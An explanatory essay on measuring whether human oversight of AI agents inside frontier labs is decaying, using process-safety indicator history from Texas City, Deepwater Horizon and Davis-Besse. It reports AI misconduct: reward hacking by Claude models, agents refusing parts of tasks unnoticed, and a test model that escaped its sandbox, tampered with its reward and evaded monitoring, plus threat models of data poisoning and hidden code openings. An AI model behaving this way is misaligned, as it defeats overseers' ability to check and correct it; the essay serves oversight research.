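# Leading indicators that human oversight of AI work inside frontier labs is decaying

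## What human checks apply to AI work inside a lab, and what would their decay look like?

Human oversight of AI work inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, consists largely of people reviewing, correcting, approving or stopping what AI systems do. These labs, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use their current models to build the next ones. Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, now do much of this work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. People still choose the goals and judge the results. But each human check takes time, and agents produce work faster than people can read it, so the checks can weaken without anybody deciding that they should.

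Human checks on AI work differ between labs and change from month to month. Anthropic has described its checks in some detail, and OpenAI has described parts of its own.

### One change, from request to running code

Suppose an engineer wants the program that filters training data to run faster. When she describes the job to an agent, she decides what it may access or change and what will count as finished. Her description can give little detail. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

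The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, some of which wait for the engineer's approval. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, usually showed its user any command that was not on the user's own list of permitted commands. Anthropic did not rate this check highly, because most users had the tool approve code changes and simple commands automatically, and those who did review them had little reason for caution, since almost nothing they saw was malicious. The engineer can also intervene by correcting the agent, redirecting it, taking over or stopping it. Other agents run without anyone approving each step, some inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach) and some outside one.

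When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase. An automated reviewer, itself a Claude model, checks the request for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between the change's stated purpose and its actual effect. Automated tests check that the change has not broken rules the infrastructure must always obey, such as a rule that two machines must never exchange network traffic. A person also reads the change and either approves the merge or sends the work back. In February, human review at Anthropic covered the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, such as the data filter, but only some research code, so a researcher's one-off analysis script might not get a human reader.

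Monitors also watch the agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three things for the company to measure in public, including the oversight of agents. The first figures appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A real-time monitor inspects actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A slower system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority are escalated, meaning that a person or system passes a doubtful case to a person with more authority or expertise.

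In February the corresponding numbers were about 10,000 flags and 20 transcripts, so the share of flagged work that a person reads in full has since fallen from one in 500 to one in 2,000. That drop alone doesn't establish decay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents, and the company may not have counted flags the same way both times.

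OpenAI runs a similar monitor over its internal coding agents. AINews reported that in roughly five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions and escalated about 1,000, including many deliberate tests, to people. People see only the interactions that the monitor marks as problematic, according to IT Brief UK, so another person will seldom review a session that the monitor passes unless the employee who ran it raises a concern. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of agents that labs deploy internally.

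### Checks on the research itself

Human checks also apply to research work other than coding. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They expect automation to shift people towards verifying that agents designed and ran the experiments correctly. Such checks are less formal than code review, because there is no set step, like merging, at which someone must approve a conclusion. A researcher looks at the outputs and decides whether to believe them, someone signs off a training run, and someone who sees an anomaly judges whether to stop for it.

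In February 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task), rolled back three days of training and altered the tasks. A check like this depends on staff noticing that the notes are odd and being willing to discard three days of work.

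Human checks can also fail without anyone noticing at first. In another case at Anthropic, Claude agents refused parts of a task, and their operators did not notice until a manual review three days later, according to a news report carried by Webull. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's August report also disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

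### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define an actor's **oversight** of AI research and development as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the outputs it wants. By this definition, an engineer who can stop any agent but can no longer follow what the agents are doing has little oversight.

**Oversight demand** is the amount of oversight the process needs, and **oversight achieved** is the amount it gets. The **oversight gap** is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. **Oversight capacity** is the ability to achieve oversight, including expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. An organisation with ample capacity may still leave much of it unused, to save money or through negligence.

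Automation can raise or lower both the capacity for oversight and the demand for it. Agents that take over routine coding free people to review, and they leave fuller logs than human colleagues do. But researchers may spend the freed hours making models more capable, which raises demand. Capacity shrinks if a lab employs fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Anthropic quotes one of its employees describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Demand falls if agents make fewer errors than people did, but rises if they make more errors, if they produce more work, or if each decision carries higher stakes.

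An invented example shows how the gap can widen even when reviewers work as carefully as before. Five reviewers receive 100 changes a week, and each change needs half an hour of close reading. Demand is 50 hours, the reviewers spend 50 hours, and the gap is zero. Six months later, agents submit 250 changes a week. The reviewers still spend 50 hours, but demand has risen to 125 hours and the gap to 75. If the lab requires a full reading before every merge, the queue of unreviewed changes grows by 150 a week. If it doesn't, people will skim some changes and never open others.

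Higher stakes also widen the gap, even when output doesn't grow. If the number of changes stays at 100 but 20 of them now affect how the lab scores its next model during training, each of those 20 deserves two hours of review. Demand is then 80 hours, and the gap is 30 hours.

Hours are a crude measure of oversight. Chan and colleagues analyse changes in the demand for oversight rather than fix an absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay and expense greater safety is worth.

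### Three cases that look alike

Suppose an observer knows only that this team's human reading time per change has fallen from 30 minutes to 12. Very different histories could explain the drop.

| Case | Changes a week | Review needed (hours) | Human review (hours) | Equivalent automated review (hours) | Human minutes per change | Oversight gap (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
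| Automated check replaces part of the human one and works as well | 250 | 125 | 50 | 75 | 12 | 0 |
| Human check has become a formality | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Volume has overtaken a constant human check | 250 | 125 | 50 | 0 | 12 | 75 |

Oversight does not decay when a lab replaces a human check with an automated one that works as well, since monitoring tools count towards oversight capacity just as reviewers do. The hard part is showing that the new check does work as well. In a retrospective test on bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have detected about one in three. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so this is good evidence that the tool adds something to human review. It doesn't show how many of the bugs caught by people the tool would have missed, and a lab would need to know that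 before removing the human reviewers.

Even when a replacement is shown to be equivalent to a human reader, that equivalence does not last indefinitely. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent. It found that many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. A lab that replaced a human reader, even on sound evidence, would therefore have to keep testing the replacement.

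A check becomes a formality when people still perform it but stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw. That rate alone is weak evidence of decay, since most requests may well be harmless. The company also observed that users paid less attention to each request as the requests mounted, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic then automated the safer approvals, with a mode that catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. We can't tell from an approval log whether this improved on the human check, because the log doesn't show what share of those actions tired users would have stopped.

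Anthropic trains its models in environments, which are practice tasks with scoring rules. An automated system reviewed these environments, and people ruled on the ones it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. The review could have fallen behind because of volume alone, even if the people ruling on flags were as careful as before.

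In a number of cases, though, human reviewers dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, and a flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Real cases will often be mixed in this way, and volume can turn a check into a formality, as the permission requests suggest. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because extra reviewers would relieve a check that volume has overtaken but would do little for one that nobody takes seriously. In the example, the weekly count of changes is enough to identify the formality. Distinguishing a sound replacement from an overtaken check requires the catch rate, which is the share of real or planted faults that the whole arrangement detects.

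### Why decay inside a lab matters

When a bad change slips through review at an ordinary software company, it usually breaks something and somebody traces the fault, but at a frontier lab it may instead alter the tools, data or tests used to build and judge the next model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for Mythos Preview, considers several ways a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) could exploit such access, such as undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or leaving hidden openings in code for those models to use. The company judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

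Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic found that misconfigured software had exposed a model's written reasoning to training in a fraction of runs. The company tries hard to prevent this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning from monitors. One missed configuration error could therefore weaken a check on all later work.

To test what happens when flawed environments stay in use, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or quality review had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulations run on both. Flawed environments were far more concentrated than in a normal training run, so the experiment shows what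 they can cause but gives little evidence of how many a lab could miss before trouble starts.

A lagging indicator counts failures or harms that have already happened, such as outages that engineers trace to a merged change. A leading indicator measures the state of a safeguard, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, and should show weakening before harm occurs. Lagging indicators can arrive very late inside a lab. For example, Anthropic did not detect that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to game its tasks until the model's training was well advanced.

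## How did process safety come to use leading indicators?

Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in hazardous plants, took up leading indicators in earnest only about twenty years ago. A major reason was an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. Before the explosion, the safety figure that BP's managers watched most closely at the refinery had been improving.

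### What BP measured at Texas City

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the events in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). While restarting part of the refinery after maintenance, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre-tall tower for more than three hours without drawing any off, contrary to the startup procedure. At one point the control system showed a liquid depth of 2.4 metres when the actual depth was 48 metres, and a separate high-level alarm never went off.

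Liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe, and its weight raised the pressure until three relief valves opened. The liquid then ran into a drum and shot out of its stack, which was open to the air. It evaporated and caught fire, most likely when an idling pickup truck backfired. The 15 people who died were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum.

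BP judged safety at the site mainly by its rate of recordable injuries, those serious enough to need more than first aid. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that this rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" rate to the visiting head of BP's refining business. The rate improved even though three people died at the refinery that year, because the official figure excludes deaths. For most of the workforce, safety counted for a tenth of the bonus and cutting costs for half. BP also used injuries to measure safety when it calculated the bonus.

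Other records at the refinery suggested the opposite. Leaks and spills from pipes and vessels ("losses of containment") rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety actions that the site completed fell from 95% to 79%, below the 90% target. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline came after BP decided in 2003 to drop that figure from the bonus formula. During more than three-quarters of the tower's startups in the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range the level instrument could read, and operators did not report it. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

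The CSB concluded that the very low injury rate had misled BP about the risk of a major accident. The most direct evidence comes from a BP vice president for health and safety, who admitted that executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. Relying on the injury rate therefore did harm, because it reassured people who had other reasons to worry.

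At the CSB's urging, BP also commissioned an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found the same confusion across BP's five US refineries. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted in Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*).

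Hopkins had described this error before, in a 2000 book about an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia. The plant had an impeccable record on injuries that kept people off work, but it managed its major hazards poorly. The company took no notice of an earlier incident with unusually cold temperatures that should have been a warning.

The error is easy to make because both figures are labeled "safety". Most workplace injuries come from hazards such as falls and vehicles, so an injury rate mainly reflects how well a company prevents those injuries. Hopkins points out that nobody in the airline industry would judge how safely an airline flies by its staff injury rate. He also reports that the safety researcher Andrew Hale traced the confusion to the Heinrich triangle, a diagram with many minor accidents at its base and a few major ones at its tip. Many readers took it to mean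 that minor accidents lead to major ones, and concluded that fewer minor injuries must mean fewer explosions.

### Why a quiet record says little

Counting major accidents would avoid that confusion, but at a single plant they are too rare for the count to be informative. Suppose major accidents at a plant happen at random, at a constant average rate of one every 50 years. The expected number in ten years is 10/50, or 0.2. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of such events, gives the chance of no accident in those ten years as e^−0.2, or about 82%.

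Now suppose that maintenance lapses and the plant becomes five times as dangerous, averaging one accident every ten years. It still has a 37% chance (e^−1) of a decade without one. Such a decade is only about 2.2 times as likely at the well-run plant as at the neglected one, so it gives a manager weak evidence that her plant is well run. She would need about 150 years without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in 50 years. A single accident is also weak evidence of neglect, because the well-run plant has an 18% chance of at least one in any decade.

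Hopkins states the general rule that a count can measure safety only if enough events occur in the period to give a meaningful rate. He calls the consequence a zoom effect. A regulator watching 500 such plants would expect ten major accidents a year and could notice a doubling fairly soon, but the manager of one plant cannot, and has to track more frequent events.

Leaks at Texas City happened often enough to distinguish a real change in the yearly count from chance. If leaks occurred at random, a yearly count of 400 would typically vary by about 20 in either direction, but the count rose by 208 in two years. Either the refinery was leaking more or its staff were recording leaks more faithfully, and both explanations deserved an inquiry.

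If a frontier lab has never traced serious harm to a fault its reviewers missed, that record is even weaker evidence of safety than the plant's. The lab's models, tools and working methods change within months, so it has no constant rate of serious harm that could be estimated from a long period without incident.

### Barriers and the holes in them

A plant can frequently check the condition of its barriers, the safeguards that keep a hazard from causing harm. In the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason made famous, each barrier is a slice of cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses, such as a corroded sensor or an untrained operator. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up.

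To see why this helps, suppose that something happens 20 times a year that could overfill a tank, and that three barriers guard against it: an operator watching the level, an alarm and an automatic cut-off. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. That gives 0.02 accidents a year, or one every 50 years, the same rate as at the well-run plant above.

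If the alarm decays until it fails half the time, the plant can expect an accident every ten years. It still has a 61% chance of having none in the next five years, so the decay probably won't show up in the accident record during that time. But if technicians test the alarm 20 times a year, they will see failures rise from about two a year to about ten within the first year.

This calculation assumes that barriers fail independently, but they often share a cause of decay. If a cut in the maintenance budget leaves all three barriers failing one time in five, the plant can expect an accident about every six years, even though no single barrier looks very bad. At Texas City, managers knew before the startup that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure valve were all malfunctioning, but nobody repaired them.

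### Dual assurance

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), turned the barrier model into a working method. HSE had investigated an earlier series of accidents at BP's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland and told BP that injury rates were no guide to the risk of a major accident. That work led to *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), known to safety engineers as HSG254, which HSE wrote with the Chemical Industries Association, a trade body.

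HSE observes that most systems deteriorate over time, and that senior managers often learn of this only after an accident, having believed that everything worked. It recommends "dual assurance", in which a company pairs a leading indicator with a lagging indicator for each important barrier. The leading indicator usually shows whether people are doing the work that maintains the barrier, and the lagging indicator shows whether the barrier works.

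The method has six steps, and HSE works through the central ones for an imaginary site that stores petrol, acids and other chemicals in 160 tanks beside a canal. First, the company appoints someone to lead the effort and involves its senior managers, who will have to act on the results. Second, it decides whether the indicators will cover the whole company, one site or one plant, and lists what could go wrong there. At the storage site, for example, operators could overfill a tank because an instrument has failed.

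The third step is to identify the barriers against each danger and write down what each should achieve. The site's instruments and alarms, for example, should correctly indicate when conditions pass safe limits. To check whether they do, the company uses a lagging indicator, the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or during a test. HSE considered counting the tanks that overflow because of a faulty alarm, but dropped the idea because the wider count already includes those cases. The wider count also includes alarms that fail without causing an overflow.

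In the fourth step the company asks which activities keep the barrier sound and sets a leading indicator for each. HSE chose the share of instrument and alarm tests that technicians complete on schedule, and the same measure for repairs. Each indicator needs a tolerance, the point at which a shortfall goes to senior management. HSE insists that the management team set the tolerance and that the person responsible for the activity have no say in it.

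In the fifth step, the company collects the data, most of which it usually has already, and presents both indicators together on a single sheet. In the sixth, it reviews the set every few years, because new processes or the loss of skilled staff can make an old indicator meaningless. HSE recommends one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones for each barrier, since busy managers soon lose interest in a long list.

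An invented example shows how the two indicators work together. In the first quarter, technicians at the site complete 198 of 200 scheduled alarm tests and find four faulty alarms. In the second quarter, they complete only 120 tests and find three. Completion has fallen from 99% to 60%, leaving 80 alarms untested, but a manager who saw only the number of failures would think the alarms had improved. In the third quarter, the technicians complete 196 tests and 24 alarms fail. With testing nearly complete again, the rise in failures suggests that repairs don't last or that the alarms are unsuitable.

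When the leading indicator looks good and the lagging one looks bad, as in the third quarter, HSE suspects that the barrier is ineffective. In the opposite case, it suspects that the company is measuring an activity too remote from the barrier. Its example is a company that counts completed induction courses when what matters is competence at one particular task.

The second piece of advice needs care because a bad leading indicator beside a good lagging one can also be an early warning, since neglected maintenance takes time to damage equipment. In the second quarter of the example, a manager who concluded that test completion was the wrong thing to measure would have discarded the only sign of trouble. For human review in a lab, the corresponding pair might be the share of changes that people review and the share of planted faults they catch.

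### Four tiers, from explosions to habits

In the United States, the investigation of Texas City led to a common standard. CSB asked industry and labour to agree on indicators, some for public reporting nationwide and others for use inside individual plants. CSB's March 2025 digest, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, describes what followed. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded in 1985, published a guide in December 2007. The American Petroleum Institute built on that guide for its Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754), which it published in 2010 and issued in a third edition in 2021.

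API RP 754 sorts indicators into four tiers. CCPS adopted the same tiers for its own guide, *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), which gives thresholds and examples.

| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A death; an official evacuation of the neighbourhood; fire damage of $100,000 or more; 500 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour | Public reporting |
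| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A recordable injury; fire damage of $2,500 to $100,000; 50 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to barriers | A relief valve opens; pressure passes a safe limit; an inspection finds a pipe wall too thin; an alarm fails its test | Internal |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Audits of the safety system; surveys of operating discipline; observations of people at work | Internal |

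The thresholds make the top two tiers comparable between companies, which report the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. The thresholds also produce some odd results. A company must record a Tier 1 event if ten barrels of petrol leak onto concrete within an hour, but if the same amount seeps into the soil over two weeks, the leak counts in neither of the top two tiers and the company may choose whether to record it in Tier 3.

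The failing alarm from the storage site would appear in Tier 3. A rising Tier 3 count is hard to interpret because it can mean weaker barriers or better reporting. CCPS says that companies starting a near-miss reporting programme have often seen the number climb at first, and it treats this as a good sign. A company can tell the two explanations apart more easily with scheduled tests, because it knows how many barriers its technicians examined as well as how many failed.

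In Tier 4, operating discipline means that people carry out every task correctly every time. CCPS offers a rough formula in which risk equals an event's frequency times its consequences, divided by operating discipline expressed as a fraction. Under this formula, risk doubles if staff follow procedures half the time instead of every time.

CCPS presents this only as an illustration, and it can understate the damage for a good barrier, because skipping a check raises the risk more when the check is more reliable. The alarm fails one time in ten when it is on. If operators also leave it switched off half the time, it fails to protect the tank 55% of the time, and the risk is five and a half times as high.

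The two lower tiers provide most of the early warning, but plants use them only internally. CCPS considers them too specific to each site for comparisons between companies. CSB had asked for national public reporting of both leading and lagging indicators. The published tiers include leading information only in the sense that a run of Tier 2 events can foreshadow a Tier 1 event. CSB nevertheless closed its recommendation in October 2022, accepting the result as an alternative to what it had asked for.

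### Does the distinction matter?

By 2009 the terms "leading" and "lagging" were widely used, but Hopkins argued that nobody used them consistently. One of his two main cases was HSE's guide. The guide's measures fall into three kinds, and HSE divides them between leading and lagging in three different ways: one in its formal definition, another in most of its examples, and a third in its rule that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging indicators measure outcomes.

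| Kind of measure | Example | Formal definition | Most examples | Input/outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Neither | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures that the activity reveals | Share of alarms that fail their test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

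HSE's lagging indicator for the storage site's alarms counts failures "either in use or during testing". It therefore mixes failures found in testing (B) with failures in use (C), although the formal definition makes B a leading indicator. CCPS has met the same difficulty and concedes that no clear line separates leading from lagging indicators in Tiers 3 and 4.

Hopkins's other case was the Baker panel, which had blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators. He thought BP's injury rate failed because it measured the wrong hazard, not because it was a lagging indicator. The panel seemed to agree in practice, since the most important indicator it recommended, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries from the process, was also a lagging one.

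Hopkins concluded that the labels matter little. A company should ask whether a measure shows how well its controls work, and whether the events are frequent enough to count. If controls fail in use often enough, he would count those failures first, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. If they rarely fail, the company should go back along the chain of causes only until it finds something it can count.

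His example is coal mining in China, where, by his figures, well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. If the industry responded with more safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved. He is also wary of activity measures because people can do more of an activity by doing it less well, as when a company trains more staff by shortening the course.

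The distinction still has some value. HSE complained that many companies collected only failure data, and so changed nothing until something had gone wrong, and that luck often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic. Requiring at least one measure from routine checks for every barrier, as well as a count of failures, guards against that habit even if the labels are untidy. Having both measures also helps to locate a problem, as the three quarters of alarm tests showed, and a single count of failures could not have done that.

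Hopkins's argument is the more convincing one for a refinery, but his order of preference depends on somebody noticing when a control fails in use. People can see and smell a petrol leak. When a reviewer approves a flawed change to a lab's training code, the fault may surface months later or never, so the count of known failures can stay low while the review gets worse.

For these checks, measures of kind B deserve more weight than Hopkins gives them, because planted faults reveal failures that nobody would otherwise find. Measures of kind A are still necessary, because a high catch rate on planted faults gives a lab no information about changes that no one reviewed.

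## Why have safety indicators failed to warn of major accidents?

Safety indicators have failed even in organisations that collected them diligently. Some measured the wrong hazard or could not detect the damage, and others became less accurate once people had something to gain from a good figure. In several cases people saw a real warning and did little about it. Much of the evidence comes from the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 and the discovery in 2002 that corrosion had nearly breached a reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio.

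### The injury rate on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, five years after Texas City, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, and killed 11 people. Executives were visiting the rig partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Insurance Journal (2012) adds that they meant to commend the crew for having no lost-time incidents, which are injuries that keep someone off work.

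The rig's worst hazard was a blowout, which had little to do with injuries of that kind. Oil or gas can push into a well during drilling, which is called a kick, and a kick that the crew fails to control becomes a blowout. BP's managers in the Gulf followed safety through a report called the Maroon Book. It had no entry for kicks, although Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced several. BP classed four of the report's measures as leading, but three of them had no figures for 2009: overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risk, and actions closed after those assessments.

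By October 2009, Transocean had had four deaths company-wide that year and was missing all five of its safety targets. But apart from deaths, the targets covered injuries and dropped objects, so trying to meet them would have done little to prevent a blowout.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists similar cases. A Phillips chemical plant had run for several million working hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 people there in 1989. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award for its injury record a few weeks before an explosion killed seven workers in 2010. These cases show that Texas City and Longford were not isolated, but they can't show that a low injury rate makes an explosion more likely, because the board picked plants that had accidents.

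After the blowout, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told employees that the accident was a "terrible exception" to an improving safety record. He cited injuries, days off work and deaths, although BP had already misjudged safety at Texas City by relying on an injury rate.

### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did have an indicator for the system that was failing. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. They found a cavity the size of a pineapple next to it. The NRC appointed a task force to find out why nobody had prevented the damage.

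NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains how the cavity formed. Reactor cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the cracked tube, and the acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining still held the water in. It was less than a centimetre thick and was not designed to hold pressure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

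From April 2000, the NRC graded each plant on its inspection findings and on 15 indicators that the plant's owner reported every quarter. It rated each finding and indicator green, white, yellow or red, and a green indicator meant acceptable performance. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the cavity was discovered.

One of the indicators tracked leaks from the reactor's cooling system. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute to leak from unidentified sources, and the indicator turned white above half that amount.

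| Period | Unidentified leakage (gallons a minute) | Colour with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | 0.06 or less | Green |
| Mid-1998 to mid-1999 | Up to 0.8 | White, but the indicator did not exist yet |
| After a repair in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 | Green |

Most of the leakage in 1998 and 1999 came from a faulty valve. After the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve, leakage settled at two and a half to four times its old level. The NRC knew this but did not pursue the difference because the rate was well below the limit. Comparing leakage with the plant's own history, instead of a fixed limit, would have exposed the change.

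A tighter threshold might still have missed the leak. The indicator measured the system's water loss, which is a poor guide to how much steel the acid is removing. The task force noted tests in which boric acid solutions corroded steel at about 10 centimetres a year, from leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly. At that rate, the acid would have eaten through the lid in about 20 months.

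The corrosion left other traces. Between late 1998 and May 2001, staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters in the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but they clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. In November 1999, a laboratory found iron oxide in them. FirstEnergy responded by changing the filters more often and installing portable air cleaners.

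None of these signs fed into an indicator, and the new grading system also made them less visible in inspection reports. GAO found that from 2000 NRC limited those reports to issues of more than minor significance. Leakage below the limit did not qualify, so inspectors stopped writing about it. The NRC task force concluded that by spring 2000 the inspectors stationed at the plant knew most or all of what they needed to work out that the lid was corroding. They knew about years of unexplained leakage, steel corroding somewhere, and heavy acid deposits on the lid at successive inspections, but nobody had put these facts together.

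Almost all the readings from other plants were green too. In a 2006 review, GAO counted more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005 and found only 156 outside green. Four of the 15 indicators had always been green at every plant, and 46 of the 103 plants had never had a reading outside green. Yet NRC put 79 plants under extra oversight at some point in those years, because of indicators or inspection findings. At least 22 of those 79 must have had all-green indicators and problems that only inspectors found.

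NRC's *Performance Indicator Program Evaluation* also concluded that the indicators had helped less than the staff had hoped in identifying poor performers early. The share of readings outside green fell from 1.18% in 2000 to 0.34% in 2005. Better performance explained some of the fall, but the staff doubted that the thresholds, which were mostly based on data from 1995 to 1997, could still reveal a decline. The industry objected to tighter thresholds, arguing that NRC had already accepted the performance of those years as adequate.

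### Records of work done

Completed inspections, closed actions and signed permits are attractive measures because companies already keep the records. In CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, 41 of 43 companies said they used leading indicators. The measures they considered most effective included completed inspections of safety-critical equipment and follow-up on audit findings. This was their own opinion, and CCPS described the industry as still "experimenting and discovering".

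A count of completed safety work is accurate only if the underlying records are. During a shutdown of Davis-Besse in 2000, FirstEnergy planned to clean the acid off the reactor lid. According to GAO, work orders and later company reports indicated that the lid had been cleaned, but staff had actually left some acid on it because the restart schedule limited how much work they could do. A tally of closed work orders would have counted this job as complete.

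Closed corrective actions can mislead in the same way. After boric acid corroded a valve at the plant in 1998, FirstEnergy promised NRC that it would improve its corrosion control programme and train the staff concerned. The NRC task force found that some of the technical staff who dealt with corrosion never received the training, and that the revised procedure still had weaknesses. NRC had issued a formal violation in 1999 but never checked whether the promised changes worked.

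On the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean required everyone to hand in a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour, and counted the cards as a leading indicator. Crew members complained that the daily quota produced needless cards, which buried the real concerns, and that safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content. Crew members were also more likely to report hazards that anyone could see. One worker reported a colleague for entering an area without safety glasses, but few people could spot a weakness in the control of the well by watching others work.

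The US National Academies' *Assessment of Other Metrics Potentially Applicable to Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities* says that completed tasks and issued permits show how ready an organisation is to work safely but do not guarantee safety. It adds that organisations often fail to check leading measures against outcomes. Activity counts are still useful for revealing missed work, such as technicians skipping 40% of their inspections, but a completion rate of 100% does not show whether anyone looked carefully.

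### When pay or reputation depends on the number

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. People can improve a figure by leaving bad events unreported or disputing which events count, and they may neglect whatever isn't measured.

Suppose a site has 20 near misses a year and its staff report 18 of them. The company then ties bonuses to the reported number. The next year it has 25 near misses, but staff report only 15. Reported near misses have fallen by a sixth even though actual near misses have risen by a quarter.

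Fear of discipline can discourage reporting. Some Transocean crew members told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they hesitated to write up unsafe acts on the company's cards because colleagues could face discipline, and one said he had seen people lose their jobs over a card. These interviews establish a motive for under-reporting, but not how much went unreported. CCPS's survey also found a few companies where a link with discipline may have discouraged reporting.

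Bonus schemes at BP and Transocean favoured other goals over preventing blowouts. Transocean based 20% of its executives' bonuses on safety, 70% on financial results and 10% on building new rigs. Its safety measures covered only injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. BP's head of drilling and completions in the Gulf had cost targets in his performance contract but no goals for process safety.

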